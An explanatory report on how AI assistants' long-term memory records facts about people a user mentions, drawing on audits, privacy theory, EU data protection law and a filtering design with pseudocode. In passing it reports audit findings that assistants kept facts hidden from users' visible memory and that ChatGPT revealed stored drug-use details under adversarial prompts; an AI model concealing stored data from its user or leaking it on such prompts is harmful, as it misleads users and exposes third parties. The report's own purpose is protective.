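# How to limit what an AI assistant's memory stores about people other than the user

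## How facts about other people end up in an assistant's memory

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude used to start every conversation with no record of earlier ones. In April 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory, and its competitors followed. Software now picks facts out of a user's conversations, keeps them, and supplies them to the model in later conversations. This lasting record is called the memory store, and each statement in it, such as "the user's sister is vegetarian", is a memory entry.

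A user who wants help with a seating plan, a custody schedule or an awkward email has to mention the other people involved, and the assistant may store what it learns about them. This report calls a real person, other than the user, whom a memory entry describes a "third party". Third parties usually do not know about the entry and have had no chance to object. An assistant that remembered nothing about them would avoid this problem but would give poor advice about families and workplaces, so a builder has to let it remember some facts about third parties but not all.

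Take an invented user, Maya, who over several weeks tells her assistant seven things:

1. Ana is her sister.
2. Ana is vegetarian.
3. Ana is pregnant and has not told their parents.
4. Ana visits on 14 March.
5. Maya's manager, Tom, is in treatment for depression.
6. Tom prefers written proposals.
7. Her son Leo, aged 7, has a peanut allergy.

Later Maya asks for a family dinner plan and, on another day, for help to prepare for a conversation with Tom. Using all seven facts, the assistant can propose a meal for 14 March without meat or peanuts and suggest that Maya put her case to Tom in writing first. It can also add a note on foods to avoid in pregnancy to a menu that Maya then forwards to her parents.

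### From a remark to a later answer

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three places from which an assistant can draw information. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. The current conversation is in the prompt, the text that the model processes before each reply. A product's memory is text stored outside the model, which the provider's software inserts into later prompts. Maya's remark about Ana therefore does not change the model, but it may change a file attached to Maya's account.

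The write path, meaning the steps between a user's message and a saved entry, starts with extraction. In the version of ChatGPT's memory that researchers know best, the model does this during the conversation. When Maya types that Ana is coming on the 14th and doesn't eat meat, the model answers her and also sends a short sentence in its own words to an internal tool called "bio", which saves it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs this sequence from users' exported data, which contains the user's message, the model's call to the tool and the tool's confirmation.

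The saved entry is a paraphrase and sometimes a guess. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare each entry with the conversation that produced it and with the user's previously saved entries. GPT-4o rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of that last group may have come from uploaded files that it was not given. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and the assistant saved "User likes Nirvana." Assistants paraphrase and guess about other people in the same way, and a wrong guess about a manager's health does more damage than one about the user's taste in music.

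Extraction can also remove the time frame from a fact. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) describes ChatGPT recording passing complaints as lasting traits. For example, a user who asks about a cough is recorded as having a persistent cough. The paper gives examples, with details altered to protect the users, but no count, so it is unclear how often this happens. If an assistant did the same with Tom, it would store his course of treatment this spring as "Tom has depression", with no date.

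*PersistBench* (2026), a test of when assistants should leave their memories unused, describes external stores of written notes as the standard design in commercial products. Maya's store might hold the same facts as seven short sentences or as a few paragraphs.

Retrieval comes next, when she opens a new conversation. Software can put all of a short memory store into the prompt, or search a long one for entries that match the request. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for remembered context when that context is likely to improve a response, and remembered details may shape a web search, such as a dietary preference in a search for restaurants. Ana's diet could therefore reach a search engine even if nobody had mentioned it that day.

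In the last step, use, the model writes an answer from the retrieved text and the new question. Maya sees the dinner plan but may not see which entries the model used.

### Separate entries and rewritten summaries

ChatGPT's first memory feature kept a list of separate memories, which the user could read or delete and which tended to go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, "dreaming", that draws on both the list and past chats. In June 2026 the company rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around this process. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Dreaming*, the process learns from many conversations at once and keeps revising what it has stored. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to a trip the user took in July 2026 once the date has passed. The user can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers.

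The summary is an overview and omits things. According to OpenAI's help page, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. This lets in more information about third parties, since an email from Ana to Maya can also supply facts to Maya's assistant. It also makes removal harder, because the user has to delete a fact from the summary, any saved memory, the chats that contain it and every connected source. A milder control, "Don't mention this again", reduces later references but leaves the source in place. OpenAI's examples of preferences that memory should respect include "don't bring up Stan again", which presumably works only while the system keeps a note about Stan.

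An assistant may store more than its visible memory shows. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, found that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both held facts about users that did not appear in the memory those users could inspect. Those facts were about the users themselves, but nothing about the mechanism suggests that facts about their relatives would be handled differently.

Anthropic's older memory system for Claude summarized a user's chats and updated the summary every 24 hours. Since August 2026, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude has saved individual topics during the conversation, in short files that the user can open, edit or delete one at a time. In the company's example, a user asks for an update to send to their manager, and Claude already has a note of who she is and how she likes updates written. *Use Claude's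 chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page, lists "The people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers. The list for the older version, which still runs for some business customers, has no such item. By default, Claude leaves out subjects such as health and religious belief.

The Next Web pointed out in *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* that saving during the chat removes the pause at the end of a conversation, when a user might have decided that the exchange was not worth keeping. For example, someone who had just vented about a colleague might have chosen not to save what they said.

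Facts about other people are easier to limit when the assistant stores them as separate entries than when it includes them in a rewritten summary. Software can block, ask about, rename or date a separate entry. In a summary, the fact about Tom may be half a clause in a paragraph about Maya's job, and if a filter removes it, the next rewrite can bring it back from the chat where she first mentioned it. Protections for summaries therefore have to cover the source material as well as the finished text.

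### How many entries concern someone else

Companies do not publish counts of memory entries about people other than the user, so outside researchers have had to ask users for their exported data. The only figure specific to third parties comes from an informal analysis. In June 2026, the researcher Kiran Garimella examined 12,112 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users who had donated their exports. He reported in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that 703 entries (5.8%) contained identifying information about a real person other than the user. These entries came from 205 of the users (27%) and included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, former partners' behavior, and colleagues' opinions of the user.

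GPT-5, an OpenAI model, labeled each entry along nine dimensions, one of which was third-party information. Garimella calls the work a first pass that took a few hours and warns that the results may not be fully correct. He spot-checked the entries with medical records but reports no error rate for the third-party label. The figure also depends on how third-party information is defined. An entry such as "the user has a difficult boss" describes a third party but probably identifies nobody, and a broader definition that counted such entries would give a higher number. The 5.8% is best treated as a rough estimate, but entries about third parties are common enough that about one user in four has some.

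Most of what Garimella found was dull. About 65% of entries recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. The trouble comes from combination. His example sets three harmless-looking entries side by side: the user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at SAP, and has a wife, Maria, who is pregnant with their second child. Anyone holding all three could probably find the user with a couple of searches, and would then have found Maria. Of the 577 users with at least three entries, the analysis put 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk. (Re-identification means working out who a person is from a record that does not name them, though in the high-risk cases a name was often part of the record.)

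The study by Dash and colleagues is smaller and more careful. It covered 2,050 entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers, mostly in the United States and Europe, 15 of whom had no entries. About 28% of the entries contained personal data as defined by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 7% fell into the law's specially protected categories, such as health. GPT-4o applied these labels, and two of the researchers also labeled 100 entries by hand. The researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time. This gives some idea of how much noise to expect in Garimella's figures, where a different model did similar labeling.

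Names turned up in 41% of the entries with personal data, or roughly one entry in nine overall. This count doesn't show how often ChatGPT writes down other people's names, because it does not separate third parties from users, and many entries record the user's own name. Some of the names may also be fictional. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a more interesting occupation for a named person, who looks like a character in a story, and the entry records a new career in sustainable fashion.

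The audits agree most closely that the model usually saves memories without being asked. Dash and colleagues searched the messages that preceded each entry for words like "remember" and "save", and found no request for 96% of entries. Zaman and Hoque, whose data also cover 766 users and appear to come from the same donations as Garimella's, ran a similar search in several languages and found no request for 95.36%. Garimella's figure is 99.4%. The last two figures probably differ because of method, since a keyword search also catches messages in which "store" or "note that" has nothing to do with memory. On any of these counts, it is unusual for a user to deliberately ask the assistant to save a fact about a relative.

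Zaman and Hoque could not provide a second estimate for third parties' health information because their labeling instructions told the model to assume that any symptom, drug or test result belonged to the user unless the user explicitly said otherwise. A parent who wrote "fever of 39, what dose?" about a child would have been counted as the patient.

People mention their family and friends often enough for an assistant to store many facts about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated conversations that shares several researchers with *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns (a turn is one message and its reply). Of the kinds of personal data it counted, only locations came up more often, by 0.1 percentage points.

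All three memory audits describe the older list of saved memories. Zaman and Hoque note that by September 2026 ChatGPT no longer showed individual entries by default, and that, as far as they could tell, its data export no longer contained them. These counts are therefore hard to repeat on the current design, and it is still unclear whether dreaming keeps more or less about third parties than the list did.

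### The person who is not in the conversation

Privacy researchers call Ana's situation interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what other people disclose. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models handle such situations, credits the concept to Biczók and colleagues and gives familiar examples. Uploading a phone's contact list exposes everyone on it. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, people who agreed to take a survey on Facebook exposed their friends' data as well as their own, without their friends' consent.

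*IDP-Bench* summarizes work by Humbert and colleagues, who trace the problem to two sources. Some data directly involve several people, like a group photograph or the fact that Ana is hiding her pregnancy from her parents. Other data appear to concern only one person but reveal something about another because the two are alike. For example, a note that a user's mother has a hereditary disease is also information about the user's brothers and sisters.

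In Kamleitner and Mitchell's framework, which Hussain and colleagues also describe, a considerate person must do three things before passing on someone else's information. They must realize that information is flowing, recognize that the other person has a stake in it, and then respect that stake. Automatic memory undermines the first step. Maya knows that she is telling the assistant about Tom, but she may well not know that it is saving anything. Zaman and Hoque found in their own trials that ChatGPT's "memory updated" notice did not appear every time.

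Garimella argues that a memory entry is a different kind of record from the chat history the provider already has. Someone looking for Tom's diagnosis in the history would have to search through a lot of unrelated material, while the entry states it in one sentence. The entry can also outlast the chat it came from. Most importantly, the assistant uses the entry, so a remark Maya made while asking how to cover for an absent manager can affect an answer months later, in a conversation about something else.

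Users have some remedies, though imperfect ones. Maya can open her settings, read what is stored and delete it. Ana and Tom can't use these controls because they are all inside Maya's account, and they can't ask for a correction to a record they have never heard of. Garimella argues that the GDPR has no clean equivalent for a system that keeps data about people whom a user merely mentions. Dash and colleagues obtained their material because account holders used their GDPR right to a copy of their data. In practice, using that right starts with having an account and knowing that there is something to ask for.

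Research has paid little attention to people in this position. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built for one user and came to affect other people. Of the 123 roles it recorded for those other people, eight belonged to someone who entered only as information in another person's messages or files. The tools researchers had built to let affected people consent or limit their exposure mainly dealt with cameras and microphones, for example by filtering out a bystander's voice. People mentioned in text have nothing comparable. If Maya has misread Tom's absences and he was never depressed, the entry will stay wrong until she finds out and thinks to change it.

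## Deciding which facts about other people are worth keeping

Tom's protection depends mostly on a decision the builder makes before Maya types his name. The builder should write that decision down as a rule. Otherwise, what gets stored depends on how the model that extracts memory entries processes each sentence, and nobody has a standard for checking its output.

A workable rule might be that the assistant keeps a fact about another person only if the user will probably make a later request that needs it. The assistant would store only as much detail as that request needs, and would leave the fact out if storing it would break the terms on which the user learned it.

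### What different requests need

Relationship-heavy tasks, meaning requests whose good answers depend on facts about other people, mostly draw on four kinds of information: a person's relation to the user, a constraint on what they can do, a date, and a past event. For common tasks, the minimum looks roughly like this:

| Task | Least information that will do | What the assistant can usually do without |
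|---|---|---|
| Planning a meal, visit or party | Who is coming, what they cannot eat or do, the date | The reason for a constraint |
| Choosing a gift | The relation, an interest or two, the occasion, earlier gifts | Income, health, the state of the relationship |
| Caring for a child or relative | The relation, medicines and allergies, appointments, daily routine | Family history that has no bearing on the care |
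| Preparing a difficult conversation | The relation, how the person likes to communicate, what the two agreed last time | Diagnoses, guesses about motives |
| Advice about a conflict | The relation, what each person did and when | Labels such as "narcissist" |

These minimums are judgments, and a builder has to test them by comparing answers with and without the omitted facts.

The reason for a constraint is often the sensitive part, and an assistant rarely needs it for planning. It can make a seating plan if it knows that two cousins should sit apart, without knowing what they fell out over. But a constraint can make its reason obvious. If the software drops the word "pregnant" but stores "Ana avoids alcohol, raw fish and soft cheese until September", most adults who read that entry will work out that she is pregnant. Leaving out the reason helps only when many different reasons could explain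 the constraint.

The rule is hardest to apply to caregiving. Someone who manages their father's medicines needs the assistant to remember the names and doses, which a privacy filter would normally remove. Advice about a conflict also requires some history, but dated events are more useful than judgments. "Tom canceled our meeting on 3, 10 and 17 February" shows a pattern and leaves room for an innocent explanation, while "Tom is unreliable" leaves out the evidence and will bias later answers about him.

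Many facts matter only during a single conversation. When Maya asks how to cover for Tom during his absences, his treatment may well affect the answer, and the model can use that fact without storing it. One test is whether Maya would have to repeat the fact in a later conversation to get a good answer. She would have to repeat Ana's diet before every family meal, but she could get help with a budget proposal without mentioning Tom's treatment.

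A mistake can affect the user or the person the fact is about. If the assistant forgets Ana's diet, Maya types one more sentence. If it forgets Leo's allergy, a child may eat peanuts. If it remembers Tom's depression, Tom carries the risk while Maya loses nothing. A builder who measures only user satisfaction will therefore store too much.

### The terms on which people share information

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. To check a flow, one identifies the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms of sharing, such as "in confidence" or "because the law requires it". Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. For example, a patient may tell a doctor about their depression, but the doctor commits a breach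 by telling the patient's employer the same fact.

Ana's pregnancy goes through several such flows. When Ana tells Maya, Ana is both sender and subject, Maya is the recipient, and the terms are that their parents must not hear of it yet. When Maya asks the assistant what a pregnant guest can eat, Maya becomes the sender and a company's software the recipient. Many people would accept this, since Maya is trying to look after her sister and might have asked a pharmacist the same question. Storing the fact changes the terms, because Maya shared it to get one menu and the company now holds it for whatever she asks next. If the assistant then adds a note about pregnancy to a menu that Maya forwards to their parents, they learn what Ana wanted kept from them. Under contextual integrity, Maya's mention of the pregnancy can therefore be acceptable even if the memory entry is not, a distinction that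 can't be made by simply labeling the fact "sensitive".

The theory is less useful where norms have not settled. People have had centuries to work out what a doctor may repeat, but only a few years to form expectations about assistant memory, so the builder has to compare the assistant to something more familiar. Storing the pregnancy looks harmless if the assistant resembles a notebook, but much worse if it resembles a secretary who works for an outside firm.

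Sandra Petronio, a communication researcher, bases her theory of communication privacy management on ownership instead. A person who confides something makes the listener a co-owner of it, and the two then have rules, spoken or assumed, about who else may know and how much. Ana and Maya have an explicit rule about their parents. They have probably never discussed one for software, so Maya has to guess what Ana would say.

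Co-ownership gives Maya a say in how the information is used. She may use what she knows to help Ana, and she may want advice about her own feelings on becoming an aunt. The rules can also change. Once Ana has told their parents, the pregnancy becomes an ordinary family fact that could help with planning for months. Tom's case depends on how Maya found out. If he told her about his treatment, she is a co-owner and must keep to his terms. If she guessed it from his absences, he never agreed to any terms, and the guess may be wrong. A memory entry that reads "Tom is in treatment for depression" doesn't show whether he told her or she guessed.

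### Storing freely or storing little

People have always written about each other's illnesses and quarrels in diaries and letters and kept each other's details in address books, and hardly anyone thinks they needed permission. A person's life consists largely of what other people did to them and with them, so an assistant that forgot third parties would also forget much about the user.

Some users badly need a record of how another person has treated them. Someone whose partner threatens them may want dated notes of each incident, to stay sure of what happened when the partner denies it or to show the police. A rule that dropped accusations against third parties, or required the partner's agreement to store them, would protect the partner instead of the user.

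People who favor storing little can accept all of this and still argue that an assistant is not a diary. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts a journal kept in a drawer with prompts that go into cloud storage, model fine-tuning and other companies' plugins. Courts in many countries may be able to order a provider to release conversations. When a user dies, relatives may read a chat history that also contains other people's private information.

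The problem grows when more people use the same assistant. If five of Tom's staff use it, the company that runs it may hold five separate records of his health, none of which he has seen. Assistants also save most of their entries without being asked, whereas a diarist chooses to write each line.

The diary argument is strong for records a user deliberately keeps but weak for those software makes unasked. An abused partner's need for records is no reason to save Tom's diagnosis when Maya mentions it in passing. A sensible rule lets users keep what they explicitly ask to keep, including unflattering facts about other people, and applies the strict conditions to automatic saving. This leaves a gap, because a user may recognize a pattern of abuse only after months, without having asked the assistant to save the early incidents. Those incidents may still be in old chats if the user has not deleted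 them.

### What European law requires

European data protection law also distinguishes between the person who keeps notes and the company that provides the tool for keeping them. In the GDPR's *CHAPTER I General provisions*, Article 2(2)(c) exempts an individual who processes personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The explanatory text in gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities* gives correspondence and the holding of addresses as examples, provided the activity has no connection with professional or commercial work. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's explainer *What is the household exemption?*, people also lose the exemption if they make the data public. Maya's notes on her family easily qualify for the exemption, but her notes on Tom may not, because they help her at work.

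The EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a catechist in a Swedish parish put up web pages about her colleagues and mentioned that one of them had injured a foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The Court held that publishing to an unlimited audience was not a private activity, and that the foot injury counted as health data. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man whose home had been attacked installed a camera that also filmed the public path and the house opposite. The Court denied him the exemption because the camera covered public space.

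In *Ryneš*, the Court also accepted that letters and address books stay exempt even when they concern other people's private lives. It added that an interest in protecting one's family could count in favor of a recording that falls outside the exemption, which is relevant to the user who documents abuse.

The provider gets no such exemption. Under Recital 18, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor acts on a controller's behalf. A company that designs the extraction and chooses when to use the results looks like a controller, although a court could see it differently. So Maya has no duties under the GDPR when she writes in her diary that Ana is pregnant, but a company that stores the same sentence for her has several.

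Under Article 5's principle of data minimization, the company may hold only data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. The list of tasks above is one way to define "necessary". Under the same article's principle of storage limitation, the company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Some time after Ana has gone home, the purpose no longer requires keeping her arrival date.

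The company also needs a legal basis under Article 6. It has no contract with Ana and has not asked for her consent, so it would probably rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit, sets out the conditions for that basis in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Someone must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the person described must not override it. Storing Ana's diet would probably meet these conditions, but storing Tom's treatment would be hard to justify as necessary, even before weighing his interests.

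Article 9 prohibits processing health data, along with data on religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which Maya can presumably give for Leo, as his parent, but not for Ana or Tom. Another covers legal claims and may permit some records of abuse. For a builder, this is probably the hardest legal problem in the area, because people often mention health in ordinary talk about family.

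### Telling people that a record exists

Article 14 applies when a company obtains data about a person from someone else. The company must tell that person what kinds of data it holds, why it holds them, and where the data came from, normally within a month. Read literally, this would require the company to tell Ana that her sister had disclosed Ana's pregnancy.

Under the article's exceptions, the company need not give notice if the person already has the information, or if notice would be impossible, take disproportionate effort, or seriously impair the purpose of the processing. Notice is also not required if the law expressly provides for the collection or if professional secrecy applies. A memory provider usually has no address for Ana, and under Article 11, a company need not gather more data about people solely to identify them if its purpose does not require their identity.

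In its draft on scraping, the EDPB accepts that a company may not have to inform people individually where this is impossible or disproportionate. Memory providers would probably make the same argument. The comparison is imperfect, because a scraper deals with strangers, while Maya has Ana's phone number. But an individual notice could also do harm by alerting a violent partner to the record of what he has done. A company that relies on the disproportionate-effort exception must still protect the people concerned, for example by publishing a general notice that its memory may contain information about people whom users mention. Such a notice is easy to publish, but Ana is unlikely to read it.

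### When a fact without a name is still personal data

Pseudonymization means replacing a name with a stand-in that someone can link back to the name using separately kept information. This alone does not take a fact outside the GDPR. The EDPB's *Pseudonymisation* (2025), a summary of its draft Guidelines 01/2025, treats pseudonymized data as personal data even when another party keeps the information needed to link the data back to a person.

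In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU qualified that position in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed some of them, pseudonymized, to the auditing firm Deloitte. People complained that nobody had told them about the transfer. According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymized data are not necessarily personal data in every case and for everyone. They may not be personal for a recipient who really cannot identify the people concerned.

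The Court of Justice of the EU held that the duty to inform depends on whether the controller could identify the person when it collected the data, regardless of whether a later recipient could. The people in that case had supplied their own comments, but the same reasoning seems likely to apply to Article 14, which covers data obtained from other sources. If it does, a provider cannot avoid the duty to inform Ana by replacing her name afterwards.

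The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which does not require a name. In one example, a hospital sends patient records without direct identifiers to an independent research institute. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on its own ability to identify the patients. A contractor that only processes data on a company's instructions cannot rely on its own inability to identify people, because the company's ability counts for both. The EDPB also warns that friends, partners and colleagues may have the extra knowledge needed to identify someone.

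On this test, "the user's sister is pregnant" is almost certainly personal data for the provider, because it knows that the user is Maya, who may have only one sister. Keeping the list of real names on Maya's phone would make her sister harder to identify, but the fact would still be linked to Maya's account. A query about meals for a pregnant vegetarian would be less likely to count as personal data for an unrelated search engine that had nothing to connect it to Maya.

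The EU is considering a European Commission proposal to change the definition of personal data. The National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reproduces the proposed text, under which information would not be personal for a holder that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), strongly urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

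In October the member states agreed to leave the definition unchanged. They would add an Article 25a on when pseudonymized data are personal, in line with *EDPS v SRB*, and reduce the duty to inform people in low-risk situations, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Either text would change little for a memory provider, because the provider can usually identify Ana through Maya.

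### What regulators have left open

The EDPB's 2026 drafts cover anonymization and scraping the web to train models. Some measures in the scraping draft would also suit a memory store: filters that exclude certain categories of data, pseudonymization, and timestamps to help keep data accurate. But European regulators do not appear to have said who is the controller of a saved memory entry, whether a passing mention of a relative triggers Article 14, or how long a provider may keep what a user said about a colleague. Builders therefore have to reason from rules that lawmakers wrote for other situations.

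Proposals that don't come from regulators mostly concern the user. *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* (Joshi, 2025) argues that companies, policymakers and civil society should use memory as a way to govern assistants, and that users should be able to confine health memories to health conversations. That would help Tom only if Maya chose to use the setting. The commentary on the OECD site suggests that providers could automatically delete conversation histories after three months. The same limit on memory entries would erase Leo's allergy and a record of abuse, but would keep Ana's secret long enough to spoil the dinner.

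### Maya's seven facts

Sensitivity alone is a poor guide to what the assistant should keep. A filter that blocked all health facts would drop both Leo's allergy and Tom's depression, but the two facts differ in who needs them and who would object to storing them. Maya is responsible for Leo's meals, and he is safer if the assistant remembers his allergy. Tom gains nothing from having his depression stored, and knowing that he prefers written proposals already gives Maya most of what she needs for their conversation.

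Ana's pregnancy is the hardest fact to decide on, because Maya may want help with it for months. It is still a secret, so the assistant should not save it for now, but that can change once their parents know. The decisions below apply to automatic saving, and software can carry them out only after it has identified who each fact is about.

| Fact | Later need | Sensitivity | Who would object | Decision |
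|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is Maya's sister | Visits, gifts, family advice | Low | Probably nobody | Store |
| Ana is vegetarian | Every shared meal | Low, though a diet can hint at religion | Probably nobody | Store, without a reason |
| Ana is pregnant and has not told their parents | One menu now, perhaps more help later | High: health data and a secret | Ana | Use in the conversation only |
| Ana visits on 14 March | Planning the dinner | Low | Probably nobody | Store until the visit is over |
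| Tom is in treatment for depression | Little beyond the current conversation | High: health data, in a workplace | Tom | Do not store |
| Tom prefers written proposals | Preparing to talk to him | Low | Probably nobody | Store |
| Leo, Maya's son, is 7 and has a peanut allergy | Every meal, trip and party | Health data about a child, but forgetting it is dangerous | Probably nobody | Store the relation and the allergy; leave out his age unless a task needs it |

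## Working out whom a fact is about and filtering it

Software can carry out the decisions in the last table only after it has worked out whom each of Maya's facts is about. Maya might type, "My sister's coming on the 14th. She doesn't eat meat, and she's pregnant, but Mum and Dad don't know yet." The message never names Ana, so the software has to establish that "my sister" and both uses of "she" mean her. Entity-aware filtering means working out whom a fact concerns and using that to decide whether to save it.

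### From a message to a decision

The first step is to find every mention of a person. Named entity recognition programs, which pick names out of text, catch "Ana" and "Tom" but can miss "my sister", "my boss" and "the guy I used to live with". Users often refer to the people closest to them this way, so a filter that looks only for names will miss many facts about those people.

The software then groups the mentions that refer to one person and matches each group to the people already in the memory store. It can mistakenly join two people or split one. If Maya's manager and brother-in-law are both called Tom, the software may join them and record the brother-in-law's divorce as the manager's. If the store lists Maya's sister Ana as two people, "Ana" and "the user's sister", Maya can delete everything under "Ana" and still leave the facts stored under "the user's sister".

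Zep, whose software stores an assistant's facts as a network of people and things, offers developers a partial remedy. According to Zep's *Deterministic entity dedupe and strict ontology extraction*, a developer can name identity properties, and the software merges two records when those values match. An account number works well for this. Without such a property, the software matches by name, according to Zep's *Customizing Graph Structure*. Users don't refer to people like their manager by account number, so a developer will probably have to combine name and relation, as in "Tom, manager" and "Tom, brother-in-law".

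Next, the software identifies the person or people each fact is about. Asking whose life a stranger would learn about from the sentence is a better test than looking at the speaker or the grammatical subject. When Maya says "I'm covering for Tom while he's in treatment," she is both, but the sentence also reveals something about Tom's health.

The software then labels each subject's relation to the user and how sensitive the fact is. With those labels it can choose among four outcomes: store the fact, shorten it first, hold it until the user has answered a question, or drop it, which leaves it usable only in the current conversation. In outline:

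```
for each fact the model proposes to save:
    mentions = names, pronouns, phrases such as "my sister"
    people   = link(mentions, people already in the store)
    subjects = everyone the fact reveals something about

    if the user asked to save it:               store
    else if the subjects are unclear:           hold
    else if the user is the only subject:       use the ordinary rules
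    else if no later request is likely to need it:  drop
    else if saving it would break a confidence: drop
    else if it is sensitive and concerns
            someone outside the user's care:    hold
    else:                                       shorten, then store
```

The filter checks for the user's own request first so that someone documenting a partner's threats keeps the record. It checks for unclear subjects next because every later check depends on knowing who the subjects are.

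Maya's facts go through as follows, assuming that the software has made the links correctly and that she has not asked it to save anything:

| Fact | Subjects | Check that settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is Maya's sister | Ana, Maya | Useful later, not sensitive | Store |
| Ana is vegetarian | Ana | Useful later, not sensitive | Store, without a reason |
| Ana is pregnant and has not told their parents | Ana, and the parents who do not know | Saving it would break a confidence | Drop |
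| Ana visits on 14 March | Ana, Maya | Useful until the visit | Store, with an end date |
| Tom is in treatment for depression | Tom | No later request is likely to need it | Drop |
| Tom prefers written proposals | Tom | Useful later, not sensitive | Store |
| Leo, Maya's son, is 7 and has a peanut allergy | Leo, Maya | Sensitive, but Leo is in Maya's care | Cut his age, store the rest |

None of the seven ends in a hold. The fact that a friend uses a wheelchair would, because it is health information about someone outside Maya's care, but Maya needs the assistant to take it into account whenever she picks a restaurant.

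Errors add up across the steps. If finding, linking, assigning and labeling each succeeded 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would succeed for about 81% of facts.

### Filtering by topic and filtering by person

Most of the filters that companies describe sort facts by topic rather than by whom they concern. Zep's *Custom instructions*, a guide for developers, gives this sample rule: "Do not extract facts about health, for example diagnoses or medications." Such a rule drops both Leo's allergy and Tom's depression, but it lets through a rumor that Tom is having an affair with someone in accounts and is about to lose his job.

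Adding topics to the list does not solve the problem. A ban on "relationships" and "work performance" would stop the rumor, but it would also stop the assistant from remembering that Maya is married and wants a promotion. Filtering only by person also loses useful facts. The rule "Save nothing about anyone but the user" would keep everything about Tom out of memory, but also Ana's diet and Leo's allergy. The filter needs both a topic label and a person label on each fact to exclude Tom's depression while keeping Leo's allergy, which is also about health, and Tom's preference for written proposals, which is also about Tom.

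OpenAI also describes filtering by topic. In its help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*, it says ChatGPT is "trained not to proactively remember sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Claude similarly leaves out health and religion by default.

Audits suggest that ChatGPT's training has not worked perfectly. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants. Users had asked for only about 4% of all entries, so explicit requests are unlikely to explain most of the health information. Zaman and Hoque studied participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and concluded that ChatGPT kept a disproportionate share of the riskiest diagnostic details when it condensed long chats into memories. In *FORGETMENOT*, ChatGPT disclosed stored information about drug use both when the auditors asked directly and when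 they used adversarial prompts.

The auditors could count the health facts that ChatGPT saved despite the training, but not those it would have saved without it, so these findings don't show how much the training achieves. Both studies of donated chats also describe ChatGPT's older memory. There is even less evidence about third parties, since *FORGETMENOT* tested leaks of their information only on Google's Gemini, as a proof of concept.

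### Three places to put the rule

A builder can write the rule into the prompt that extracts memories, run a separate check before anything reaches the store, or design the store so that it has no place for unwanted facts. The documentation for each of three widely used memory tools, Zep, Mem0 and LangChain's LangMem, describes at least one of these options.

Filtering in the **extraction prompt** takes the least extra computation, because the model is already reading the conversation and the rule needs no extra call. Mem0's *Platform Custom Instructions* tells developers to list in ordinary language what to include and exclude. Developers can write a rule about people, but Mem0's examples go by topic or type of data. One, for a health app, includes symptoms, medications and treatments and excludes "personal identifiers". If a model applied that literally to Maya's remark about Tom, it might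 remove his name but keep the depression, and the entry would read as if Maya were the patient. Another example, for a financial adviser, includes "family changes", which could lead the model to store facts about spouses and children.

Mem0 lets developers give one set of instructions for memories about users and another for what an AI agent learns about its own work, such as which tools fail. It doesn't offer a third set for memories about people the user mentions.

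*Custom instructions*, Mem0's guide to its open-source version, warns that broad prompts let unrelated facts through. It recommends short examples that resemble real messages, including some whose correct output is an empty list. This is good advice for filtering facts about third parties. A developer could include one example that pairs a message about a colleague's illness with an empty list, and another that pairs a message about a child's allergy with one entry.

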